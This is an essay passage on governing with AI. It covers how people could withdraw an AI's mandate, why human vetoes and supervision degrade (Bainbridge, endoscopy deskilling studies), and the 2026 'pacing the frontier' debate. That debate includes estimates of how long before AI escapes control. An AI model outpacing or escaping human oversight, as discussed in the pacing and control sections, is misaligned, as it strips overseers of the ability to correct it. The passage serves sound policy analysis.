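An AI that only advises would leave much of the existing risk in place, since people could still choose to fight a war they knew was dangerous. It would also decide what information its users hear, and a government that listens to only one adviser is easy to mislead.

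An AI that carries out human goals can be faster and more competent than officials. But it would pursue a badly written goal, or a president's plan to cancel the next election, as faithfully as a good goal.

Letting people withdraw the machine's mandate to govern gives later generations a way out. Parliament could make the mandate lapse every five years unless members voted to renew it. Unlike an ordinary power of repeal, this would return control to people even if parliament did nothing.

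Whether an AI could keep the peace depends largely on who can withdraw its mandate. If 190 governments set up an AI to prevent wars and any of them can leave at will, a government that plans to invade its neighbour will leave first. If two-thirds of them must agree to dismiss the AI, the invader can't escape its authority, but neither can a small country that the AI treats unjustly. Humanity would still govern itself under the two-thirds rule, though each country would lose some of its independence.

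Yudkowsky proposed the most ambitious arrangement in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with someone who wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful AI that knew this would give them box B. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to do the same for humanity, by working out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where those wishes agreed, and he thought it should be easier to block an action than to approve one.

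The diamond example makes the idea look simpler than it is, because the person can open the box and see who was right, whereas nobody can ask a wiser version of themselves. Someone who would agree to an operation if they understood it has not yet agreed to it, and on Estlund's view the same applies to being ruled. Informed people might also agree on little. If they would still disagree about territory or religion, the AI would have to leave those disputes alone, even though they are among the most likely causes of war. Yudkowsky considered letting someone preview the outcome and veto it, but that person would have to judge a whole future in one sitting.

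### Why a veto may not work

In all but the last of these arrangements, someone has to notice when the AI is wrong and be able to take over. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. But people's attention slips after about half an hour of watching for rare faults.

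Operators also forget how to do the work. They usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than before but have had less practice. Bainbridge warned that automation can seem safe at first because the people watching it used to do the job by hand, but the next generation of operators will never have done so. When a computer decides faster than a person can, the person cannot check each decision as it happens, only whether the results look acceptable.

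A study of Polish doctors seemed to show this happening within months. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

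On the days with AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent. A manager who looked only at the later months would conclude that AI was helping, but the doctors' rate before AI was introduced was 28.4 per cent. The difference between those two rates could be due to chance.

The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and the clinics changed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues could not test this because they had no data on how long each inspection took. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.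 A later review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill in this way.

A Norwegian trial points the other way. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before they had AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. Their rate fell to 36.3 per cent after they stopped using it, which was no real gain over their original rate once the researchers allowed for differences between the patients.

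The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without, and may have got used to its help and paid less attention when it was off. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the Polish result was a lapse of attention that people can recover from, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. But neither study covers a case like the finance ministry, where officials went years without writing a budget and newcomers had never written one.

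Organisations can keep people practised at handling things that rarely come up. Airlines make pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they catch. A ministry could likewise plant bad decisions among the AI's real ones for officials to find, and let officials write part of the budget themselves every year. But planted mistakes have to be ones that people already know how to recognise, so the test would reveal little about whether officials could catch errors that only a superintelligence would make. Each real mistake caught would also cost more as the AI improved, since officials would need as much training to catch fewer mistakes.

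### Slowing the loop

Even well-trained officials cannot judge a system that changes faster than they can study it. In 2026 some of the people building AI asked for a way to slow it down.

On 28 July, employees of the leading American AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for setting the pace of that research. As The Decoder pointed out, they wanted the ability to slow down and were not asking for a halt. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier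 Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identify three claims behind the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to slow down is a good response. They are unsure how soon full automation could happen or how dangerous it would be, but recommend cheap preparations now. That seems sensible, because a system for checking on rival countries' AI research would take too long to build once it was needed.

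Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies have to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he said that their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission.

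No law forces either company to hurry, as Sacks says, but a company that slows down alone may lose its place to the other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) therefore compares them to two prisoners who would both gain by cooperating but are each tempted to betray the other. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to slow down together.

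In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside the companies, limit the speed of self-improvement, and control the pace of AI in general. He rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

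The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

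A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because the company can keep working with the previous model. Suppose the old model would take 120 days to develop a successor and the new one works twice as fast:

- With no wait, the new model finishes in 60 days.
- With a 14-day wait, the old model does 14 days' work and the new one does the remaining 106 days' worth in 53, for a total of 67.
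- With a 90-day wait, the total is 90 + 15 = 105 days.

In this example, the 14-day rule gains a week per model, and the 90-day rule gains about six and a half weeks. If either rule applied to every improvement, it would set a minimum generation time and so rule out singular growth, but that would do little to help a government that needs two years to pass a law. A rule that covers only much more capable models would also tempt companies to advance in many small steps.

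Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the offer is far too small. He calculates that if AI is six generations away from escaping control, Anthropic's rule would delay the escape by only 84 days, even if all progress stops during each wait. With the numbers above, the delay would be 42 days. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do.

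In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments and audits but doubts that they would be enforced effectively, because a company could write reports that satisfy the law and reveal little. He adds that companies have not given outside evaluators the full access they promised. Unless results can be checked, a government would not know when to use its power to block a model.

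Others think the plan would restrict too much. Sacks calls it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow, as VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). That worry is fair for audits, but much less so for a waiting period that applies only to the most capable models. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, distinguishes between two ways AI could build better AI. People can use it as a tool, as smiths used iron tools to make more iron, or it can plan and build its successor alone. The article argues that only the first is happening, that banning it would hold back medicine and safety research, and that people must keep real control of AI development.

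Most supporters of pacing would agree about real control. But one kind of research can turn into the other without anyone deciding that it should, as when the finance ministry's officials went on signing budgets they no longer wrote. A waiting period would at least give researchers a regular time to check how much they still understood.

OpenAI's leaders want a limit on ability as well as speed. In a memo published on the same day as Amodei's plan, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. They warned that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This warning is close to Danaher's worry, and it counts against every arrangement in which people would supervise a superintelligence.

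Representative Greg Casar wants to ban such systems outright and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A 2025 open letter with more than 50,000 signatories, which the Center for AI Safety described in its newsletter, called for a ban until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and there was "strong public buy-in". The second condition gives the public a say, whereas companies could wait out a 90-day delay and then carry on without asking anyone. But the letter leaves open whose approval would count, and a majority in the United States could not consent on behalf of people in India or people born in 2100.
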